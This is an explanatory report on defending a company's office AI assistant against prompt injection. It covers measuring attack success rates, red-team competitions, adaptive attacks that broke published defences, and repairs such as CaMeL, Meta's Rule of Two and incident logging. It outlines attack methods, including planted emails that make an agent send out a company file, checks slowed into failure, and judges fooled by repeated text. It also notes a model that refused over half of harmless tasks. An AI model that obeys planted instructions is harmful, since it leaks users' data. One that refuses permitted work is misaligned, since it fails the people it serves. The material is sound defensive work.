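An attacker can exploit the office assistant whether it fails open or closed. If it fails open, text that slows down the check also switches it off, so an attacker could overload the check to get a contract sent out. If it fails closed, the same text blocks legitimate work. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made such checks reason at length, which multiplied the tokens they generated by 13 to 63 and their latency by up to 148. One planted document could slow down every agent that shared the check.

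The office assistant should refuse to send email, run commands or change files if the check hasn't finished, because a delayed email usually does less harm than a leaked contract. It could still answer from text already in the context, with all tools and automatic image loading switched off. OWASP recommends this kind of reduced service under heavy load. If an assistant's refusals are dangerous, as when it passes on urgent medical messages, a person should take over when the check fails.

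The check also needs its own work limit, but a careless limit can leave part of the input unchecked. If the check reads only the first 4,000 tokens of a document, an attacker can put the harmful instruction after them. The software should either split a long document into parts and check each one, or keep the unchecked part out of the context.

The testers replace the safety check on the copy with a stand-in that answers late or never. They then ask the assistant to send an email containing a canary, and check the test mail server as well as the reply. They also let a late approval arrive after the assistant has refused, to see whether the software sends the email anyway. Finally, they make the deadline expire after an email has gone out but before the assistant has recorded it, because an automatic retry could send it twice.

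## What a test result shows

The office company's tests produce counts, such as six leaks in 20 runs with a planted document and none in 20 with a calendar invitation. Testers usually summarise such counts as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a goal defined in advance. The rate depends on what the testers count as an attempt and as a success, which attacks they tried, and how often the attacker could try again.

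### Deciding what to count

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025 shows how much the definition of success matters. Participants planted instructions in material that AI agents would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met both conditions. About 16% made the model carry out the action. The higher figure is the right one for the office company, because it loses a contract price whether or not the reply mentions it.

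The denominator can change the success rate even more. Participants made 271,588 attempts, chose 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the judged ones. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which is reasonable because real attackers also make failed attempts that nobody sees.

The office testers have already defined a successful attack in their test cases. They should also decide beforehand what counts as an attempt and how many runs to make, because a tester who stops after a chance streak of failed attacks will report too low a success rate.

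### Why an attack works once and then fails

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can respond differently to the same text. The document search may also return different files on another day, and the supplier may have updated the model.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Reruns worked comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even for these the researchers report only that the success rate was 50% or more. Some of this drop is expected because an attack that works one time in five enters the collection only if it happens to work when someone tries it, and it will usually fail when rerun. The office testers should rerun every successful attack, for example 20 times, and report the new rate separately from the first success.

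### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1−p)^k

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so an assistant with a 1% attack success rate has little protection against an attacker who needs only one leak.

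Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and each attempt in the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the chance of success within 100 attempts is 43% instead of 63%, because repeated attempts never succeed in the immune half. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first. Testers who want to know what happens within 100 attempts should therefore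 make 100 attempts in at least some scenarios.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the office assistant resists 300 attacks in a row. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. When every attack fails, 3 divided by the number of attacks approximates this bound.

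The bound is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs can't show that.

A clean report can rule out little when an attacker can try repeatedly. Putting the bound into the formula for repeated attempts gives 1 − 0.05^(k/n) as the highest chance of at least one success in k attempts that is compatible with n clean runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for 100 attempts |
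|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Finding no successful attacks in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with an attacker who is more likely than not to succeed within 100 attempts. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the testers did, the upper bound on their chance of success is always 95%. To lower that bound to 5% for 100 attempts, the office testers would need 5,840 runs without a successful attack, or about 12 days of continuous testing at three minutes per run.

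The testers also need to be careful about combining results. If all 480 runs in their grid were clean, the upper bound for the whole mixture would be 0.6%. But each combination of entry point and effect had only 20 runs, so its own upper bound would be 14%. These separate bounds matter because an attacker who knows that calendar invitations work better than emails will send only invitations.

The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models that write compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average attack success rate of 10.7%, but the rates for four kinds of attack ranged from 0% to 5%. Someone who had tried only those four would have reported a much lower average. More runs with the same attacks would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

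### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, often for other models. AgentDojo, a 2024 framework that became a popular way to test defences, has a fixed collection of attacks and tasks set in a workplace chat service, a travel service, an office workspace and a bank. These attacks are easy to repeat, which makes them good for checking whether an update has made an assistant worse. But a developer can end up with a defence that stops only the attacks in the collection.

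An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks came from automated search, two kinds of machine learning, and a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

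Two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in over 95% of cases. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed in 71% of cases. Human competitors eventually beat all 40 challenges in the competition. On a selected subset, they succeeded every time as a group, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

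A figure of 95% here means that the search found a working attack for roughly 95% of test cases, usually after many failures. It doesn't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would work. The adaptive attackers also got more tries, which explains part of the gap. One of the automated methods allowed 160 attempts per case. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 160 attempts would be 80%, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures.

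The attackers also had help that an outsider may lack. For example, their search received the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. But an outsider who can't see the office assistant's replies could still rent the same model and build a copy of the assistant to practise on. The company should therefore include at least some adaptive testing by people who know which filters it uses, and report the results separately from those of the fixed tests.

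### The Gray Swan competition

The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was adaptive too, since participants saw the agent's response and could try again. It had 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize fund. Agents used tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on software in 15 and operated a graphical interface in eight. The main results cover 37 of the scenarios.

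Every model failed at least sometimes, with overall failure rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the fewest scenarios in which any attack succeeded, but that was still 13, or 35% of the scenarios.

Attackers in the competition had unusual advantages because they saw the conversation up to the point where their text entered it and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because attackers had only one turn and limited time, and a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

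The reported uncertainty is probably also too small. The success rate for agents that used tools was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow makes sense only if the attempts were close to independent, but participants reused what worked, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. With different participants, the rate could easily have fallen outside the interval.

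The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test set built by attacking a weak model can therefore make a strong one look nearly invulnerable.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on deployed agent products. That contest should be closer to the office company's situation, because a product includes defences outside the model.

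### Seven results for one model

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, and they may all be correct.

| Result | Test | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Public competition | Successes among about 12,000 attempts |
| 1.4% | Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | Successes among all attacks the model encountered |
| 2.5% | Replay of the competition's successful attacks | Successes among 2,679 attacks |
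| 4.7% | Gray Swan benchmark | One strong attack |
| 8.0% | Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Successes among all attacks the model encountered |
| 35% | Public competition | Scenarios with at least one success |
| 63% | Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success within 100 attempts |

Anthropic produced the browser results itself, using its own adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. Each result is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a rate of 1.4% means roughly 30 to 45 successes. The percentage alone doesn't show whether those successes all came from one environment or were spread across every environment in the test.

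### Developers' figures for newer models

OpenAI published two kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One came from an outside test, in which Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from two competition rounds held earlier that year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The estimate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

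In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, which used an automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, so 0.21% succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts is about 3%, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same programme, so the in-house result could overstate Astra's resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

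Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 look better still. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

Opus 5 and Astra were tested in separate comparisons, so the difference in their rates doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the tests must have differed, perhaps in the choice of attacks or the model's settings. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Opus 5 had a tenth of Sol's rate in Anthropic's comparison, and Astra had about a third of Sol's rate in OpenAI's, which is some evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks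 better. Only a test of both models with the same attacks and settings could confirm this.

Another reason to be cautious about rising scores is that developers may train their models on known attacks. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that beat their models in its competition. This helps them improve the models, but a model trained on such attacks may do better on the next benchmark than against an attacker with a new idea.

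The setting can affect a test result more than the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the programming result would badly underestimate the risk of using an assistant that clicks through web pages.

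VentureBeat reports that in programming tests of the newer Claude Opus 4.8, a single attack attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attack tool, Shade, made the attempts. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 0%, but this difference doesn't show that the newer model was worse at resisting attacks, because the environment and the attacks may have changed.

Anthropic also had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. For Opus 5, it reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is an excellent result, but the headline goes beyond the evidence. Zero successes in 129 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios where an attack would succeed, and a determined attacker can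 look for scenarios the test didn't cover.

### When the judge is wrong

Testers can't read thousands of replies, so they often use software to score them. If an attack aims to cause an action that leaves a definite trace, such as sending an email, a simple program can check whether the assistant made the forbidden tool call. Judging whether a reply conceals something is harder and usually requires a language model. In the Gray Swan competition, a language model scored replies from 0 to 10, and a score above 7 counted as a successful attack. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't check it against the new data, so a different threshold might have changed the reported success rates.

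A judge's small errors matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose five of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge catches four of them but also mistakes 1% of the 995 failures for successes, which adds about ten false alarms. The report then shows about 14 successes instead of five.

Successful attacks that the judge misses also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches only 80% of successes, 300 runs without a reported success give an upper bound on the attack success rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. The problem is much worse if the judge consistently misses one kind of attack, because extra runs won't reveal it.

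An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge instead of the assistant. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, since models tend to echo repeated text. The high score didn't show that the defence was weak. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to make sure none succeeded only by exploiting the scoring.

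The office testers can mostly rely on canaries and other markers instead of a judge. When they need a judge, a person should read every result it labels a success. The testers should also run the judge on some known successes and count how many it misses, because if successes are rare, a random sample of the results it labels failures will rarely contain a missed success.

### When one success is enough

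A confirmed success proves that an attack is possible, no matter how many other runs fail. Its severity depends on what the attacker gained. Suppose one run in the grid of 480 exposes the key to every mailbox, while 40 others produce a wrong delivery date. Averaging all 41 successes would obscure the exposed key, so that result belongs at the top of the report as a separate finding.

The success rate for that finding is still very uncertain. The one success is 0.2% of all 480 runs, but 5% of the 20 runs for that combination, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25%. The testers should repeat that combination, perhaps 100 times, before anyone describes a success as rare.

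Even a low success rate can make harm likely when an attacker targets the whole company. If an outsider sends a planted email to all 500 employees and each email independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 92%. The company might accept that risk if the attack only produces a wrong delivery date. But if it targets the mailbox key, one success would expose everyone's mail, so the company should assume the attack will eventually work.

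Testers can describe severity by recording what data or device the attacker reached, how many people were affected, whether the company could undo the damage, and whether an employee would have noticed the attack. They should report severity separately from the success rate, since multiplying the two would bring back the problems of the threat scores.

### What another tester needs to repeat the test

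A report that says only "attack success rate: 2%" can't be checked. For the office assistant, another tester would need:

- the dates of the test and the exact versions of the model, the assistant's software and its extensions
- the system instructions, permissions, filters and approval settings, and the model settings that control randomness and length of reasoning
- the full text of each attack, where the testers planted it, and the ordinary request that triggered it
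- what the attacker knew, what feedback the attacker received, and how many attempts were allowed
- the definition of success, the method of judging and the judge's measured error rates
- the number of attempts and successes for every combination, including the control runs and the runs in which the planted text never reached the model
- any runs the testers left out, with the reason, and any planned tests they didn't carry out
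- the logs, the state of the copy before each run, and the steps for resetting it

Counts are more useful than percentages because a reader can calculate confidence intervals from them or combine them with later results. A result of "0%" could mean no successes in five runs or in 5,000.

The attack texts are dangerous to circulate, so they belong in an appendix that only the people who repair and retest the assistant can open. Similarly, the Gray Swan organisers published their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, and gave the full data to government institutes in the UK and the US.

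Even with all this information, a second tester may get a different rate. If the assistant leaked the canary in six of the first tester's 20 runs and four of the second tester's 20, chance is enough to explain the difference. If it leaked in none of the second tester's runs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the testers should check whether the supplier has changed the model and whether the planted document still reaches the context.

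## Repairing weaknesses and testing again

Suppose the most serious finding in the office company's report is a leaked file. A tester sent an email from an outside address, an employee asked the assistant about a delivery, and the assistant sent the tester a new email with a company file attached. This happened in seven of 20 runs.

The company could block the attack at any step, but some repairs are more reliable than others. If the software can't attach files, this attack fails whatever the model does. A filter or a better-trained model only makes the attack less likely to work.

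### What each repair guarantees

The table lists six repairs, roughly from the firmest guarantee to the weakest.

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or permission | Every attack that needs it | Misuse of the remaining tools | Little, if few people used it |
| Keep untrusted content away from sensitive actions | Planted text that tries to start those actions | False facts in the same text | Tasks in which a document determines the next step |
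| Restrict files and network access | Access to anything not on the permitted list | Leaks through permitted services | Delays when someone needs a new site or folder |
| Require confirmation | Actions that an attentive employee recognises as wrong | Careless approvals | Interruptions |
| Train the model to resist | Most attacks similar to those in training | Unfamiliar attacks | Refusals of some harmless requests |
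| Filter inputs and outputs | Attacks the filter recognises | Attacks in unfamiliar wording | Loss of harmless text that looks suspicious |

The company should first ask whether the assistant needs to attach files to outside mail at all. A working login doesn't answer this, because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may open a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there.

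The company can also vary the tools by task, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. Answering a question about a delivery date requires mail search but no way to send files. Lists of permitted tools are difficult to write for a general assistant. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 open-ended tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. Progent, which adjusts an agent's tool permissions as it works, became much less useful because accurate rules were hard to set for so many tools.

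A sandbox can limit a tool to certain files and network addresses. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends running tools this way and checking the model's output against fixed rules before acting on it. But a sandbox around the laptop's command tool wouldn't have kept the file from leaking, because the assistant sent it through the company's own mail server. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a restriction that would fit this case better. The software marks sensitive data when a tool reads it, then blocks any call that would send it to an unauthorised destination.

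Confirmation depends on the employee paying attention. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who see constant requests may start approving everything. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes software that asks less often. It derives rules from the employee's request, and the employee confirms them once before any tool runs. But employees may find it harder to judge rules in advance than to check a finished email.

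Training has made some models much more resistant to attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against each of five models without outside defences. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that the last result may only reflect the attacks they tested. A low rate can also result from a model's limited ability. Attacks succeeded in just 2.1% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks and may have been unable to carry out many attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the test environment resembled an attack.

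Filters have trouble with instructions that an agent needs to follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. In the AgentDyn tests, two filters blocked so much helpful text that agents completed almost no tasks, and a third provided too little protection. *AgentWatcher* (2026) addresses this problem by telling its filter to accept instructions from a source the user named. At the office company, that exemption would help a dishonest packaging firm, because the employee asked for the firm's email.

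### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is the best-known attempt to keep untrusted content away from sensitive actions. Suppose an employee writes, "Send our order form to the contact named in the packaging firm's latest email." CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the email, extract the contact's address, fetch the order form, send it.
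2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program, fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter labels the address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another keeps track of that origin.
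5. Before sending the form, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If the address is unknown and came from an outside email, it can ask the employee or refuse.

The first three steps follow a design Willison published in 2023. That design stopped an email from adding steps to the plan, but an attacker could still change the address and receive the form through a legitimate step. The labels and the policy check prevent this.

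CaMeL would stop the leak in the office finding at the first step, because a plan for answering a question about a delivery contains no command to send a file. A false delivery date in the email could still end up in the answer.

### CaMeL's results

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the test framework with fixed attacks, while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests by other researchers confirmed the security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL on all four AgentDojo settings to compare it with its own defence.

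| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| Banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| All four settings | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |

The banking rows combine two models and leave out attack runs that didn't finish. Few attacks worked even without policies, because about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations needed a step that the plan would never contain. The policies blocked the rest but also blocked legitimate work, such as paying a bill according to a file.

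Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can approve the use of particular untrusted data before seeing it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels recording where data came from can't solve this problem, because they show that the payment details came from the file but not whether the bill is genuine.

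The guarantee also depends on correct software. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter stopped tracking untrusted values when a program inserted them into a longer text. Its tracking also didn't cover the loop that retries a failed plan, so an attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by observing which attempts the policy blocked.

AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Every AgentDyn task requires this, and Li and colleagues found that CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely on those tasks.

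An assistant that operates a screen needs even more flexibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model prepare alternatives for many possible screens in advance. The paper reports keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. With one attempt, the same model completed 28% of the 109 tasks. An attacker could also steer the agent between the prepared alternatives, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the plan already has the agent close.

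Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap that appears when several agents work together. One agent can paste text from an outside source into its request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as trusted. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to zero when the researchers made agents send instructions and outside data through separate channels. In a different set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

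### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The office company may not be able to rebuild its assistant around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to check a design. Until prompt injection can reliably be detected and refused, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
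- It can change things outside itself or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The office assistant has all three. For a similar mail assistant, Meta suggests reading only mail from trusted senders, removing access to private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option suits an office best, since employees need to read strangers' mail and use company documents.

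In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as leaks, unlike his own "lethal trifecta". But he objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can be dangerous even without private data. For example, a mail assistant with no access to company files could still send phishing emails from the company's address. One of the rule's authors accepted this criticism and described the rule as a minimum standard.

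The rule also applies to each session separately, so a planted instruction could enter the office assistant's notes in a session without access to private data and take effect in a later one where the assistant has that access. The software should therefore keep treating such notes as untrusted in later sessions. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

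### System design or better training

Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is still a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends narrower agents, in which untrusted input can't trigger any consequential action.

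Other people expect training to reduce the problem enough. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security weblog's commentary on Meta's rule of the same name, complains that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still say prompt injection can be fixed. The case for training is stronger than that complaint suggests. Attack success rates have fallen sharply in newer models, and a trained model can judge whether an instruction makes sense in its context, which a fixed rule can't. A strict design also limits what the assistant can do even when nobody is attacking, and it may still let through a forged bill.

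The disagreement is largely about how small a failure rate has to be. Adaptive attackers have broken defences that looked nearly perfect on fixed tests, and an attacker can email all 500 employees at almost no cost. The argument for a design limit is stronger for actions the company can't undo, such as sending out a confidential file. A well-trained model may be enough for summarising a newsletter, where a mistake does little harm.

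Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models lose less function under CaMeL, a strict design. Progress in training could therefore reduce the function lost in exchange for guarantees, though the guarantees would still be needed.

### Three repairs for the leaked file

The company is considering a filter, a confirmation prompt, and a rule that bars outside mail once untrusted text has entered the conversation.

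Suppose the filter catches 99% of planted emails, and the rest work 35% of the time, as in the test. If an outsider emails all 500 employees and each later asks a question that brings the email into the context, the chance of at least one leak is about 83% (1 − 0.9965⁵⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The filter would greatly reduce the chance that a single email causes a leak, but it isn't enough on its own.

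The confirmation prompt would stop the leak if the employee noticed the unfamiliar address or the attachment. The software, not the model, has to write the prompt and show the exact recipient, text and file. If each employee uses the assistant to send ten emails a day outside the company, employees will see a total of 5,000 prompts a day. Showing the prompt only when the conversation contains untrusted text would reduce that number.

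The rule would stop this leak every time, as long as the software recognises untrusted text by its source. But it would stop the assistant from reading the packaging firm's email, checking the delivery date against the contract and replying, which is the kind of work the company bought it for. The rule also covers only mail, so a planted instruction could still make the assistant put data into a web address or a calendar invitation.

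A finer rule could check where the recipient came from. *ROPE* (2026) requires a sensitive value, such as a recipient, to come from the user or from a party the user explicitly named. This would block the tester's unknown address and allow a reply to the packaging firm. However, if the firm itself had planted the instruction, it could receive a competitor's prices in that reply.

The best repair for the office assistant combines these ideas. Once untrusted text has entered the conversation, the software should block attachments and invitations to outsiders, as well as web requests to unapproved addresses. The assistant may still draft a reply, but an employee must approve the final text and recipient. The company can keep the filter as an extra layer if it doesn't block too much ordinary mail. Employees would have to attach files themselves, which is a small loss compared with losing replies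 altogether.

### Testing the repair

Testers start by repeating **the original case** with the same email, file and question. If the attack still worked 35% of the time, 20 failures in a row would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. Such a run would therefore show that something had changed, but not that the repair was responsible, because the email might have stopped appearing in the search results.

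To test the rule itself, testers bypass the model and send the forbidden tool call straight to the software. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes testing a permission system this way, as if the attacker had already fooled the model. The testers should also make the same call on the isolated copy with the repair switched off. In the *Bounded Agents* tests, some attacks failed even without the defence because an earlier step was missing, and such a failure could be mistaken for a successful repair.

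**New variants** keep the attack's goal but change how the attack is carried out. The planted text could arrive in an invitation or a shared document, and the data could leave as pasted text, a web request or a calendar event. Some variants should take effect only after several messages or in a new conversation.

Testers who know about the repair then try to defeat it. They look for outside text that the software treats as trusted, such as a stranger's email forwarded by a colleague. They check whether a summary loses its source label when the assistant saves it as a note or passes it to another agent. They also try to disguise a harmful email so that an employee approves it, and to make the assistant change the rule's settings.

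Testers should run the same set of **ordinary tasks** before and after the repair to see whether it has made the assistant less useful. The set should include tasks that require the assistant to follow legitimate instructions in a document. If the assistant completed 80 of 100 tasks before the repair and 74 afterwards, chance could explain the difference, so the testers should repeat the newly failed tasks and find out why they failed. Some failures are easy to fix. For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format because CaMeL's planning model writes its program before seeing any output. The testers should also count how often the assistant asks for approval.

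### Changes that call for another test

A repair can stop working when something else changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including prompt-injection cases in continuous integration, the automatic tests that developers run whenever they change software. The office company can choose the tests according to the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model settings | All planted-content tests and ordinary tasks |
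| System instructions or filters | Earlier successful attacks, new variants and ordinary tasks |
| New tool or tool description | Every entry point that could lead to the tool, and direct forbidden calls |
| Wider permission or new trusted address | Direct forbidden calls, and attempts to send a canary by the new route |
| Document search or stored notes | Whether planted text reaches the context and keeps its source label |

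The company should also repeat the direct calls after any change to the interpreter, approval screen or other software that enforces a rule, even if the model is the same. If the supplier can update a rented model without notice, the company should run a small set of tests on a fixed schedule as well.

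## Monitoring an assistant in use and responding to attacks

Once the office assistant is in daily use, the company has to notice attacks its testers missed, work out what happened and limit the damage. Investigators need good records because the model may respond differently if they repeat a request. An industry guide, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), therefore advises keeping the model's raw output.

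### What to record

A trace is a record of everything the assistant did while handling one request, divided into spans that each cover one step, such as a model call or a mail search. In the penetration test that leaked a file, a trace would link the employee's question about a delivery, the tester's email, the model's tool call and the outgoing mail. A record of the conversation alone might show only an ordinary question and reply.

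| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, account and a trace number shared by all steps | Which steps belong to the same request |
| Each piece of context and its source | Which mail, page, document or note contained the attacker's text |
| Versions of the model, its settings and the system instructions | Whether anything had changed since the last test |
| Raw model output, and each tool call with its arguments and result | What the assistant tried to do, what it did and where data went |
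| The permission or key used, and any approval | Whose access the attack used and what the employee saw before approving |
| Changes to stored notes | Whether the attack could return in a later conversation |
| Tokens read and written, including reasoning tokens, with time and cost | Which step used the extra computation |

The company should save the text of a web page as well as its address, because the attacker can edit the page afterwards. It should also save tool arguments in full, because a log that shortens long web addresses may cut off the part that contained the stolen data.

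The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies in five countries published together, warns that agents' logs are often bulky and repetitive. Much of the repetition comes from saving the whole context at every step. In the earlier example of a 20-call task, the model reads 250,000 tokens, but its final context contains 22,000. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it by number would reduce the stored context by about 91%.

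The software around the model should write the records and send them to a server where the assistant can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. It also warns that some tools work outside the area the company monitors. Investigators should therefore compare the traces with the mail server and firewall logs.

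### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software records its activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a common format for recording a model call, and related conventions cover agents. Shared field names let a company combine records from different suppliers without converting each one.

The standard isn't finished. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They were still marked as in development on 21 August, with no official release. The office company can use them now, but it should note which version it uses and check its alarms after each update, because an alarm that relies on a renamed field would stop working without anyone noticing.

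By default, OpenTelemetry's software for recording calls to OpenAI models does not save prompts and replies, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Someone has to turn that setting on. Leaving it off protects privacy, but an investigator could then see that a request used 20,000 tokens without being able to see what the model was working on.

### Privacy and retention

Full records of the office assistant's activity would contain parts of 500 people's mailboxes. A thief who broke into the log server could read them without attacking the assistant. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) notes that storing prompts raises privacy concerns. In some countries, the company must consult employee representatives before it monitors staff this way.

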